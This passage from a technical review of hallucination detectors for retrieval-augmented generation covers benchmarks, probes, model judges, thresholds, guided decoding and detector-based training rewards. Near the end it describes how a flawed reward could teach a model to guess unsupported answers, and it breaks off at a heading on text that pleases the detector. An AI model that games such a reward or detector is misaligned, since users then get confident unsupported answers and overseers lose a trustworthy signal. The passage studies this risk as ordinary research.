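The next table compares the calculated scores for the three best judges with the published scores of other detectors. Adding back the 25 missing responses would lower the judges' scores by at most about 0.01.

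| Detector | Fitted to RAGTruth labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned language model from 2024 | Yes | 0.839 |
| LettuceDetect-large and 14B probe, averaged | Yes | 0.820 |
| LettuceDetect-v2-2B, which writes out the spans | Yes | 0.818 |
| LettuceDetect-large | Yes | 0.792 |
| pplx | Not by the researchers | 0.79 |
| jev | Not by the researchers | 0.77 |
| Observer probe, Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 0.763 |
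| gpt-6-sol | Not by the researchers | 0.76 |

At their default thresholds and without any labelled examples from the researchers, the best 2026 judges do about as well as a probe trained on 15,090 responses. A text-based detector has the highest published score. Rathmayr and colleagues cite the RAG-HAT and LettuceDetect-v2-2B results and do not claim to beat either.

RAGTruth has been public since before these judges existed, so their developers may have trained them on it. Its responses all come from 2023 models, and a judge that catches their mistakes may miss subtler ones by current models. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues used one prompt per task and asked gpt-6-sol for a verdict without an explanation, so a better prompt or more reasoning might improve its score.

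In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), jev's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.788 with a generic question and 0.880 with one about faithfulness to the source. The labels in that test appear to come from a model judge, and the faithfulness question was that judge's own prompt, so some of the improvement may come from adopting the judge's definition. On two LLM-AggreFact sets and SummEdits, another set of summaries, the choice of question changed the AUROC by less than 0.03.

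Some of gpt-6-sol's many false alarms may also be real errors that the annotators missed. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older summarisation datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two people reviewed 141 summaries on which the two models and the original label did not all agree. In 44 cases, both models found unsupported text in a summary labelled as grounded, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of them. When both models accepted a summary labelled as ungrounded, the reviewers agreed with them in only 27 of 40 cases.

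On QAGS-C, the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. These gains are probably too large, because the reviewers were two of the paper's authors and saw the models' explanations before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussion, the models' own verdicts counted as votes. Nobody reviewed the summaries where both models agreed with the label, so any errors the models shared with the label would remain. Blind review of a sample of gpt-6-sol's false alarms on RAGTruth would show how many are real errors that the labels missed.

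### Access, explanations and timing

Outside checkers are practical because they work with any generator, including one behind a commercial interface, and some can show a user what is wrong. LettuceDetect marks the unsupported words, and a model judge can also give a reason. This explanation can help a reviewer find the disputed claim in the passage, but it may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict, and it can persuade the reviewer to accept a wrong verdict.

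Text checkers are also easier to extend to other languages. LettuceDetect supports seven, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) trains versions for Icelandic and Danish. The training data consists of answers that a language model writes with labelled errors. Training on induced errors has the drawbacks described earlier.

The generator's internal signals are convenient to use because the model already computes most of them as it writes. A detector such as RAGognizer can score each token as it appears, before the user sees a complete sentence. External checkers can also run during generation, but they need enough text to form a claim. SynCheck, for example, runs AlignScore on each new sentence. Internal signals are also more relevant when a developer wants to know whether the generator used the retrieved passage.

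The observer probe works with any generator, as outside checkers do, but it doesn't explain its score.

### When to combine detectors

Rathmayr and colleagues combine the probe with LettuceDetect by taking a weighted average of their scores:

$$s = 0.45\,s_{\text{LettuceDetect}} + 0.55\,s_{\text{probe}}$$

If LettuceDetect scores a response 0.2 and the probe scores it 0.9, their weighted average is 0.585, just above the default threshold. The average has an AUROC 0.060 higher than LettuceDetect-large alone (95% interval 0.050 to 0.070). Its expected calibration error is 0.037, compared with 0.101 for LettuceDetect and 0.073 for the probe.

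The researchers used the test data to choose the weight, but this made little difference to the ranking. Equal weights give almost the same AUROC, although F1 falls from 0.820 to 0.804.

Averaging helps when the two detectors are similarly accurate and make different mistakes. A simple model shows how different the mistakes need to be. Suppose both scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for grounded and ungrounded responses. Convert each AUROC to $z$, the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores among responses with the same label, an equal average of the standardised scores has

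$$z_{\text{average}} = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

LettuceDetect-large's AUROC of 0.864 gives a $z$ of 1.10, and the 14B probe's 0.894 gives 1.25. The combined AUROC of 0.924 gives 1.43, which implies a correlation of about 0.34 between their scores. Averaging the two would beat the probe alone at any correlation below about 0.77. MiniCheck has a $z$ of only 0.42 in the same test, so averaging it equally with the probe would help only if their correlation were below about −0.11. Real scores don't follow these distributions exactly, but the calculation shows why averaging a good detector with a weak one can do worse than using the good one alone.

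The two detectors differ most on summaries, where the probe scores 0.838 and LettuceDetect scores 0.746. LettuceDetect scores slightly higher on business overviews, at 0.897 against 0.880. They may also complement each other because LettuceDetect can respond to a single bad token, while the probe averages over the whole response. But both learned from RAGTruth's labels, so part of the gain from combining them could come from predicting the annotators' habits more accurately.

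SynCheck provides further evidence that adding internal signals to an entailment score can improve detection. In its ablation, AlignScore was the most important input, but removing the measure of the passage's influence still lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03. The gain might be smaller with a better checker. Replacing AlignScore with MiniCheck in SynCheck would test this.

A *cascade* consults a second model only when the first model's confidence is low. In Liu and colleagues' best cascade for RAGTruth, pplx passes its least confident cases to the next model. This raises balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, also 1.9 points above gpt-6-sol. They used the test data to choose what share of cases to pass on, but choosing it on separate data lowered balanced accuracy by at most about half a point. A majority vote among three decision models did worse than pplx alone, because the two weaker models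 can outvote the strongest.

Performance also depends on how the second model's result is used in the final decision. Rathmayr and colleagues replaced LettuceDetect's score with the probe's when LettuceDetect was uncertain. AUROC rose by 0.019 to 0.029, but the best possible F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042 because a single threshold had to work for scores from two different detectors. Liu and colleagues' cascade avoids this problem because each model makes its own yes-or-no decision.

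Neither group combined a strong 2026 judge with an internal signal. That test matters most for developers who can already afford such a judge. They could score a few hundred labelled responses with both methods, use half of them to choose how to weight the two scores, and compare the combination with the judge alone on the other half. If the combination did no better, the internal signal would be worth using only if it saved money or made something useful possible during generation.

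## Setting the threshold and counting the running cost

Once a developer has picked a threshold, the usefulness of the flags depends heavily on the base rate.

### One detector at several base rates

Suppose a detector flags 80% of ungrounded responses and wrongly flags 15% of grounded ones. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of grounded responses that it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

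The detector's precision depends on how common ungrounded responses are, even though its AUROC stays the same. If half of 1,000 responses are ungrounded, it raises 400 correct flags and 75 wrong ones, a precision of 0.84. If one in ten is ungrounded, it raises 80 correct flags and 135 wrong ones, and precision falls to 0.37. If one in fifty is, it raises 16 correct flags and 147 wrong ones, and precision falls to 0.10, so a reviewer reads about ten flagged responses to find one ungrounded one.

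These invented rates are close to those of real detectors. Yeh and colleagues report that LUMINA, at the threshold that works best on the test data, catches 78% of Llama-2-13B's ungrounded RAGTruth responses with a precision of 0.78. Since 46% of the responses are ungrounded, LUMINA must also flag about 19% of the grounded ones. If only one in ten responses were ungrounded, its precision would be 0.32.

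When ungrounded text is rare, reducing false alarms raises precision more than catching more ungrounded responses does. If one response in fifty is ungrounded, raising the invented detector's recall to 100% lifts its precision only from 0.10 to 0.12, while halving its false alarms lifts it to 0.18. The judge pplx, described earlier, misses nearly a third of ungrounded responses but wrongly flags only 3.2% of grounded ones, so its precision at the same rate would be 0.30.

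The observer probe shows the same effect on real data. With a threshold of 0.5, its F1 is 0.763 on all RAGTruth test responses, 34.9% of which are ungrounded. On responses by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where the rate is near 10%, Rathmayr and colleagues report an F1 of 0.404 to 0.405. If recall on those responses is between 60% and 80%, precision is about 30%. The lower base rate explains most of the drop, since the same change in rate would reduce the invented detector's F1 from 0.77 to 0.50. The probe is also worse at ranking these two models' responses than at ranking the full test set. Averaging its score with LettuceDetect's raises F1 on the two models' responses to between 0.563 and 0.579.

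### How often recent models write ungrounded text

Vectara, which sells the HHEM detector, relaunched its hallucination leaderboard in late 2025. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of ungrounded summaries at launch, 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length. The leaderboard excludes refusals, so a model that declines difficult articles can look better than it is.

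*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a second Vectara leaderboard, which covers summaries, question answering and text written from structured data. It uses FaithJudge, a model judge prompted with human-labelled examples of errors. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

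The next table applies the invented detector to 1,000 responses at some of these rates:

| Generator (2024 or 2025) | Measured by | Ungrounded | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | FaithJudge | 20.7% | 166 | 119 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | HHEM | 13.6% | 109 | 130 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | FaithJudge | 11.9% | 96 | 132 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FaithJudge | 6.3% | 50 | 141 | 0.26 |
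| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | HHEM | 3.3% | 26 | 145 | 0.15 |

For most of these models, more than half of the flags would be wrong. Developers have since released stronger models, and the articles on Vectara's leaderboard are deliberately difficult, so an application with short, simple passages could have a much lower hallucination rate.

Both leaderboards also rely on automatic detectors, which make mistakes of their own. If a detector flags a share $m$ of responses, the true base rate is

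$$\pi = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose HHEM catches 80% of ungrounded summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's true rate is then 4.1% if HHEM never flags a grounded summary, but 0.4% if it wrongly flags 3% of them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same assumptions give 17% and 14%. Measured rates are therefore least reliable for the best models, where false alarms can make up most of the count. A developer who has measured a detector's recall and false-alarm rate on labelled data can use the same calculation to estimate the base rate in an application.

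### Calibrating on local data

Rathmayr and colleagues weighted their training examples so that grounded and ungrounded responses counted equally, which makes the probe's scores behave as if the base rate were 50%. This does little harm on the pooled test set, where the expected calibration error is 0.073 to 0.088 and F1 at the default threshold is within 0.006 of the best F1 at any threshold. On individual tasks, the calibration error reaches 0.121.

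If only the base rate changes, a developer can correct the score $s$ without new training:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $p$ is the corrected probability and $\pi$ is the local base rate. With a base rate of 10%, the last term is $-\log 9$, so a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.1, and a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.5. A developer who wants to flag responses that are more likely ungrounded than not should set the threshold on the raw score at 0.9.

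This correction assumes that the detector separates the two groups as well as it did in training, which isn't true for GPT-4's responses. With local labels, a developer can fit a logistic regression whose only input is the score's log-odds. The regression fits a slope and a constant, so it can also correct scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough. LUMINA's score isn't a probability and has no default threshold, so a developer needs local labels before using it to flag anything.

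If 10% of responses are ungrounded, a random sample of 300 labelled responses will include only about 30 ungrounded ones. That is enough to estimate the base rate to within about 3 percentage points, but a recall of 80% only to within about 14. Labelling the 100 highest-scoring responses out of 1,000 and a random 200 of the other 900 is more efficient. Each of those 200 then counts as 4.5 responses, because they represent 900.

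Each task needs its own threshold. In RAGTruth's test set, the ungrounded rate ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% across the three tasks, so the invented detector's precision would range from 0.54 to 0.91. Scores can also shift between tasks, as with LUMINA's low scores for summaries, so Yeh and colleagues recommend evaluating each task separately.

Any change to the detector also calls for a new threshold. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged their probe's scores with LettuceDetect's. When they tuned the probe's penalty on large weights, the average ranked responses slightly better, but F1 at a threshold of 0.5 fell by 0.011, probably because the stronger penalty pulls scores towards the middle.

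### Showing, reviewing or withholding a response

The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged response. Suppose an ungrounded response that reaches a user costs $10, a review by a person costs $1 and always finds the error, and withholding a good response costs $2. If $p$ is the calibrated probability that the response is ungrounded, the expected costs in dollars are:

| Action | Expected cost |
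|---|---|
| Show the response | $10p$ |
| Send it to a person | $1$ |
| Withhold it | $2(1-p)$ |

Expected loss is lowest if the system shows the output when $p$ is below 0.1, sends it for review when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.5, and withholds it when $p$ is above 0.5. At a base rate of 10%, these two thresholds correspond to 0.5 and 0.9 on the observer probe's raw scale.

Reviewers also miss errors, especially subtle ones such as the mistaken date range in the ultrasound answer. If they miss a quarter of them, a review has an expected cost of $1 + 2.5p$ and is the cheapest option only when $p$ is between about 0.13 and 0.22. Above that range, withholding the answer is better, so a developer should measure how many errors reviewers catch before paying for reviews.

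Showing the response with a warning takes almost no extra computation, but it leaves the user to check the response. If nine warnings in ten are false, users are likely to stop reading them. Marking the suspect words gives the user less to check.

A detector that runs during generation can stop the model partway and show only the text so far. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested this with LEMON on Llama-2-13B's answers to questions. At a threshold that kept 90% of the text on average, the share of ungrounded text fell by more than 43%, and 73% of the answers were complete. The rest stopped early, which may make some answers, such as recipes, useless.

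This is one of LEMON's best cases. Across all thresholds, it left less ungrounded text than token probability did in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, and the two tied on Qwen2.5-3B's business overviews. The researchers got these results by trying every threshold on the test data. A developer would still need labels for a new model's output to know which threshold keeps 90% of its text.

### Time and memory

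Fast attention software never stores the attention weights, so a detector that needs them has to use a slower routine. On Llama-2-13B, the two versions of LEMON added 6% and 8% to the time per generated token. The 6% version added 2.6 milliseconds: the detector itself took 0.3, and most of the rest went on extracting the weights and updating the graph. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured this on a single example, so the added time could differ for long passages or on a server that handles many requests at once.

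The memory a detector needs depends on which attention weights it uses. For a 4,000-token input to Llama-2-7B, the full set takes 1,024 × 4,000² × 2 bytes, or about 33 GB at 16-bit precision. The lookback ratio uses only the weights for generated tokens, which take about 8 MB per token at that length. In principle, a developer can therefore process the passage with the fast routine and switch to the slower one when the response begins.

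LUMINA's two passes take 0.54 to 0.88 seconds per response on an H100 GPU, as reported earlier.

The observer probe and LettuceDetect are faster, even on the older A100. These are the average times per response on RAGTruth:

| Detector | Time on an A100 |
|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-base | 53 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large | 81 ms |
| Observer probe, Qwen2.5-3B | 60 ms |
| Observer probe, Qwen2.5-7B | 119 ms |
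| Observer probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 120 ms |
| Observer probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 198 ms |

Which detector is faster depends on the length of the text. When Rathmayr and colleagues included the shorter HaluEval examples, LettuceDetect-large averaged 37 ms and the 3B observer 49 ms, so developers should time both on their own passages.

Running the 14B observer and LettuceDetect-large sequentially takes 279 ms. Running them in parallel on separate GPUs should take 198 ms, the time the slower detector needs alone, but in a test on one machine with two A100s, the parallel run took 1.33 times the expected time. At that ratio, it would take about 263 ms, and saving about 16 ms hardly justifies a second GPU.

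The probe reads a layer near the middle of the model, so an observer could be even faster if it stopped there and skipped the remaining 40% to 50% of the layers.

LEMON's 6% overhead adds about 0.4 seconds to a 150-token response, which is longer than the slowest observer takes to check the finished text. The measurements come from different GPUs, so the comparison is rough. But an observer needs memory for a second model, about 6 GB for 3 billion parameters at 16-bit precision and 28 GB for 14 billion. It also works on the finished response, so a developer who wants to withhold bad responses can't show the text as the model writes it.

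### Numeric precision

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. This slightly changes every hidden state, so a probe fitted on the original states may become less accurate. The accidental mismatches in Rathmayr and colleagues' project lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16, which shows how much this can matter. The team did not test its released probes on compressed models. A developer who wants a 4-bit observer should fit a new probe on its hidden states, which takes under an hour per model on an A100.

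Switching to another GPU of the same type is less concerning. The probe's scores on hidden states from a rented A100 matched those from the original cluster almost exactly.

A mismatch produces no error message. A developer can catch it by saving a few hundred responses with their original scores, rescoring them after every software or hardware update, and investigating any change in the scores.

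### When the generator is behind an API

For a generator that is available only through an API, the options are:

| Method | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, ReDeEP, LEMON | No, because they read the generator's internals |
| RAGognizer | Not on the generator, but its trained model can score the finished text |
| Token probability | Only if the API returns probabilities |
| LUMINA | Only with an open model that reads the response in the generator's place |
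| Observer probe, LettuceDetect, entailment checker, model judge | Yes |
| Comparing several sampled responses | Yes, but each sample is another paid request |

A provider can also update the model behind an API, which may change the base rate even if the developer's software stays the same. A threshold chosen for a model that writes ungrounded text 10% of the time will produce mostly false alarms if an update cuts the rate to 2%. A sudden change in the share of flagged responses is a warning sign that is easy to monitor. Labelling a new random sample will then show whether the base rate or the detector has changed.

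## Using the detector to choose between continuations

A detector can also help while the model is still writing. The software samples several continuations, scores them with the detector, and keeps the one with the best score. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of ways to generate text from language models, calls this classifier-guided decoding.

### Why an attention score has to rank chunks

Some methods adjust the choice of every token. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), for example, raises the scores of tokens that fit the passage, so a model given a text about "Paris 2024" writes "Paris" even if its stored knowledge favours "Tokyo".

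A detector based on attention can't rank candidates for the next token, because the lookback ratios at each step are the same whichever token is chosen. They differ only from the following step on, when the model processes the chosen token.

Longer continuations allow the detector to compare candidates. In an eight-token chunk, the ratios at the first step are the same for every candidate, but those at the other seven steps can differ. The chunk's last token doesn't affect its score, because the model hasn't processed that token yet. If the last token is a wrong number, it can affect the detector's scores only in the next round, after the software has accepted the chunk.

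Ranking chunks also removes one weakness of the lookback ratio, which is that the ratio changes with the length of the passage and the response. Competing chunks follow the same text, so length affects them all equally.

### Lookback Lens guided decoding

Chuang and colleagues built this procedure around their detector:

1. Sample eight continuations of eight tokens each from the text so far.
2. Average each continuation's lookback ratios over its eight steps.
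3. Use the trained classifier to estimate the probability that each continuation is grounded.
4. Append the continuation with the highest probability and discard the other seven.
5. Repeat until the response ends or reaches its maximum length.

A 104-token response takes 13 rounds and 832 sampled tokens. Sampling the eight candidates in parallel shortens the wait, but the model still has to generate eight times as much text.

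Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama-2-7B's summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles only. They then used it to guide the same 2023 model on three other datasets:

| Method | XSum summaries judged faithful | Natural Questions answered correctly | MT-Bench, faithfulness | MT-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.0% | 71.2% | 6.08 | 5.10 |
| Guided by Lookback Lens | 58.6% | 74.2% | 6.27 | 5.10 |
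| Guided by Vectara's entailment model | 59.0% | 74.2% | 6.12 | 5.03 |
| Guided by DeBERTa, same training data | 44.1% | 72.5% | 5.72 | 4.99 |
| Guided by hidden state, layer 28 | 48.9% | 73.0% | 5.71 | 5.06 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations, with scores out of 10. Its faithfulness score rose from 6.08 to 6.27, but this is weak evidence because the score covers only 50 questions.

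Using Lookback Lens to choose between continuations reduced the number of unfaithful summaries of 1,000 XSum articles from 510 to 414, a drop too large to attribute to chance. In one example, greedy decoding added the sum "$100m (£64m)", which isn't in the article, and Lookback Lens gave low scores to the chunks that included unsupported details. Vectara's entailment model did equally well, but it was trained on far more labelled examples.

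The gain on Natural Questions is weaker evidence about the detector, because the score there measures whether an answer contains a reference answer, which tests correctness rather than grounding. The hidden-state classifiers had AUROCs below 0.6 on windows from a new task, yet they raised the score by 1.8 to 2.7 points, almost as much as Lookback Lens did. Sampling in chunks may help on this dataset regardless of the detector. Choosing one of the eight chunks at random would test this, and it would be a better baseline than greedy decoding on XSum too.

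GPT-4o both labelled the classifier's training data and judged the XSum summaries, so the classifier could have learned to choose text that GPT-4o tends to rate highly. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the DeBERTa and hidden-state classifiers learned from the same labels and didn't improve the summaries. Vectara's model wasn't trained on those labels and still reached 59.0%. But using GPT-4o for both tasks makes the near-tie between Lookback Lens and Vectara's model hard to interpret.

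The results on Llama-2-13B were weaker. Chuang and colleagues used the detector from the 7B model, converting the larger model's ratios with the regression described earlier. On XSum, greedy decoding scored 52.9%. The transferred detector improved this by 3.2 points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 articles. Vectara's model, which needs no conversion because its only input is text, raised the greedy score by 6.7 points to 59.6%. On Natural Questions, greedy decoding scored 74.0% and Vectara's model 74.4%, while the detector trained on the 7B model's news summaries brought no significant improvement.

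Chuang and colleagues also varied the chunk size on the 7B model:

| Guide | XSum, 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens | Natural Questions, 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 53.2% | 58.6% | 57.7% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| Vectara's entailment model | 57.3% | 59.0% | 62.1% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 74.4% |

Lookback Lens did worst on XSum with four-token chunks, where only three steps can differ between candidates. The entailment model improved steadily with chunk size on both datasets, as expected for a model designed to check complete claims. At 16 tokens it scored 4.4 points higher than Lookback Lens on XSum, so the two tied at eight tokens partly because that chunk size suits Lookback Lens.

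### How much a modest detector can gain

Suppose the software samples two independent candidates, and each is grounded half the time. Both are grounded with probability 0.25, and then any choice is right. Both are ungrounded with probability 0.25, and then any choice is wrong. In the remaining half of cases there is one of each, and the detector picks the grounded one with a probability equal to its AUROC:

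$$P(\text{chosen candidate is grounded}) = 0.25 + 0.5 \times \text{AUROC}$$

On eight-token windows from a new task, Lookback Lens has an AUROC of 0.66, which gives 0.58. A random choice gives 0.50 and a perfect detector 0.75. (The resemblance to the 58.6% on XSum is a coincidence, since that figure describes whole summaries and eight candidates.)

If each candidate is grounded with probability $p$ and the AUROC is $A$, the improvement over a single sample is

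$$p(1-p)(2A-1)$$

Suppose the generator samples two continuations independently, each grounded with probability $p$, and the detector picks the one it scores as more likely to be grounded. With an AUROC of 0.66, this raises the chance of a grounded continuation over a random pick by 8 percentage points when $p$ is 0.5, 2.9 points when it is 0.9 and 0.6 points when it is 0.98. The gain is small at high $p$ because both continuations are usually grounded already.

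However, small improvements per chunk add up over a whole response. Suppose a response has 13 chunks, each grounded 95% of the time independently of the others. The whole response is then grounded 51% of the time. Choosing between two candidates for each chunk raises the rate per chunk to 96.5% and the rate for whole responses to 63%. With eight candidates and normally distributed scores, the rate for whole responses would be about 77%.

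The actual improvement on XSum was much smaller than this. One likely reason is that the eight candidates aren't independent. The same model generates them all from the same text, so if it has misread the passage, all eight may repeat the mistake. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can't correct an error if none of the eight samples is right. The AUROC of 0.66 may also be too optimistic here, because it compares chunks from different responses. Telling apart two continuations of the same sentence could be harder. A developer can measure this by labelling several continuations of each prefix.

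### SynCheck and backtracking

Lookback Lens guided decoding can't undo a chunk after accepting it, and it has to accept one of the eight candidates even if all of them score badly. The decoding method that Wu and colleagues released with SynCheck in June 2024 avoids both problems. It scores whole sentences and can reject every candidate.

Each of SynCheck's four kinds of signal is meant to catch a different failure:

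- Low token probabilities suggest that neither the passage nor the model's memory contains the answer. SynCheck uses the lowest probability in the sentence and a length-adjusted average.
- High uncertainty suggests that the model can't settle on how to use what it has. The measures are the entropy of the predictions and the *local intrinsic dimension* of the activations, an estimate of how many directions they vary in.
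- A small change in the predictions when the passage is removed suggests that the model is relying on memory.
- A low score from AlignScore suggests that the model used the passage but misinterpreted it.

A small neural network, trained on labelled sentences, combines these signals into one score. During decoding, the model first writes greedily, one sentence at a time, until a sentence scores below 0.7. The software then deletes that sentence and starts a *beam search*, which develops several versions of the response in parallel. At each step, the search samples six next sentences, discards any that score below 0.85, and keeps the two versions with the highest average scores. It stops when one version is complete or no sentence passes.

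Wu and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth's three tasks and on three sets of biographies. For one of the biography sets, they took passages about other people and swapped in the names of famous subjects, so the passage contradicts what the model remembers. They split each response into single claims, then measured the share that the passage supports and the number of claims. For Llama-2-7B, the results were:

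| Task | Supported, greedy | Supported, guided | Claims, greedy | Claims, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62.8% | 76.8% | 10.9 | 4.3 |
| News summaries | 71.6% | 77.0% | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Business overviews | 44.0% | 52.9% | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| Biographies, FActScore subjects | 48.9% | 50.7% | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Biographies, famous people | 76.6% | 87.0% | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Biographies, altered passages | 60.3% | 73.5% | 7.6 | 3.5 |
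| Average | 60.7% | 69.7% | 9.8 | 6.3 |

Only the news summaries improved without getting shorter. In question answering, guided responses contained roughly 1.0 unsupported claims, down from 4.1 under greedy decoding, but supported claims also fell from 6.8 to 3.3, so the user loses about half of the correct information. For Mistral-7B, the average share of supported claims rose from 61.9% to 66.8% and the number of claims fell from 9.7 to 8.1, although the share of supported claims in the FActScore biographies fell from 48.2% to 43.9%.

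Much of the improvement comes from ending the response early. When Wu and colleagues stopped at the first low-scoring sentence and skipped the beam search, the average share of supported claims was 68.0% for Llama-2-7B and 68.8% for Mistral-7B, with just over five claims per response. The beam search restores some of the lost content, but it lowers the share of supported claims for Mistral-7B. Shorter responses don't fully explain the improvement, because the guided versions still had a larger share of supported claims than greedy decoding when Wu and colleagues compared only the first few sentences of each response.

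A simpler use of SynCheck is to sample six complete responses and keep the one with the best average score. Over all six tasks, this did no better than greedy decoding for either model, because it did worse on most of the biographies. But on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions, it raised the supported share to 74.5% and kept an average of 9.3 claims. That is most of the improvement beam search gave, with more than twice as many claims as beam search kept. For Mistral-7B, it raised the supported share on questions only from 72.5% to 73.7%, so it makes sense for developers to try both methods on their own data.

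A separate fact-checking system, which combines retrieval with a Llama model, judged the outputs in these tests. SynCheck was trained on RAGTruth's human labels and, for biographies, on labels from a different entailment model. The improvements are therefore less likely than those on XSum to come from a bias shared by the detector and the judge.

The method takes a lot of compute. SynCheck has to run the model a second time without the passage for every token, and the beam search generates six candidate sentences for each one it may keep. Wu and colleagues estimate that with six GPUs, one per candidate, the method would take as long as an ordinary method that runs the model with and without the passage.

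### Stopping without alternatives

Stopping a response partway, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues did with LEMON, takes less compute than sampling candidate continuations or rewriting the output.

Stopping is also much easier to evaluate than choosing between chunks. The text before the stopping point is the same as without the detector, and LEMON's score for that text doesn't depend on what comes later. Researchers can therefore simulate any threshold on finished responses and reuse the existing labels. Choosing between chunks produces new text, which a judge must label.

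A lower threshold for stopping removes more ungrounded text but also more of the response. Bar-Shalom and colleagues plotted the ungrounded share of the displayed text against the share of text displayed, and summarized the curve by the area under it. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the area averaged 8.9 for LEMON and 12.3 for token probability (lower is better).

LEMON's advantage over token probability is larger on the models with the more reliable human labels. On those three models, all from 2023, the averages are 4.3 for LEMON and 8.1 for token probability, a reduction of 47%. On the three models whose outputs Qwen2.5-32B labelled, they are 13.6 and 16.5, a reduction of 18%. As with the AUROCs, the smaller reduction could be due to wrong labels or to newer models making subtler errors. The best case, described earlier, comes from the human-labelled group.

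### Detector scores as a training reward

Sampling extra candidates requires more computation for every response. A developer can instead do the extra computation once, during training, by using the detector's score as a reward in *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to produce outputs that receive higher rewards.

In October 2026, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, applied this to a system with three roles. One version of the model rewrites the question, one selects passages, and one writes the answer. All three share the same frozen weights and each has its own small trainable adapter. They also share one reward:

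$$R = F_1(\text{answer, reference}) - 0.08\,H$$

The first term, F1, measures word overlap with a reference answer. $H$ is a risk score between 0 and 1 from a small classifier, the critic, whose inputs are the lengths of the vectors that selected attention heads produce. The critic has only a mild influence: an answer with an F1 of 0.5 scores 0.492 if its risk is 0.1 and 0.428 if its risk is 0.9.

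The critic was trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers and no passages, so it learned to detect false answers rather than unsupported ones. Its AUROC was 0.759 on new TruthfulQA pairs. A second critic, trained on RAGTruth's labels with the same kind of features, reached 0.741 on RAGTruth, so the features carry some information about support. But Jia and colleagues don't report an AUROC on RAGTruth for the first critic, which they used as the reward.

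GPT-4o-mini judged how many answers to RAGTruth's questions contained an unsupported claim. The strongest competing system, MMOA-RAG, also trains several roles together but rewards only word overlap:

| Model | MMOA-RAG | With the critic in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 32.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-13B (2023) | 31.0% | 27.7% |

These reductions are promising, but they don't isolate the critic's effect. Jia and colleagues trained their system without the critic but reported only how well the answers match the references, not how many are ungrounded. The two systems may differ in other ways that matter.

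They also ran a useful control in which they shuffled the critic's scores among the answers in each training batch. The penalties kept the same sizes but no longer had anything to do with the answers. On RAGTruth with Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Reward | Recall | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 43.8 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| Shuffled critic scores | 38.2 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Real critic scores | 48.1 | 38.2 | 47.9 |

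The real scores did best on every measure, most clearly on recall, but random penalties produced about half of the gain in F1 and more than half of the gain in exact match. Either random penalties help training, or results vary between runs by a point or two. Repeating each run several times and counting the ungrounded answers each time would show whether each explanation is correct.

One example from Jia and colleagues shows how such a reward can go wrong. The question was why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia died, and none of the selected passages gives the cause. The model gave the grounded answer, "not mentioned". The reference answer was "stroke", so the overlap was zero, and the critic added a penalty for high risk. A model that receives this reward often enough would learn to guess when the passage lacks the answer, though Jia and colleagues present the example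 as the critic detecting a problematic output.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) also trains a model with a probe's score, but multiplies it by two other scores, one for whether the text is legible and one for whether it stays on topic. The model from before training assigns both by reading the text. An unreadable response therefore gets no reward, even if the probe scores it highly. The model learns to retract or correct its own claims, and most of the reported reduction in hallucinations comes from these retractions and corrections rather than from making fewer errors initially.

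### Text that pleases the detector

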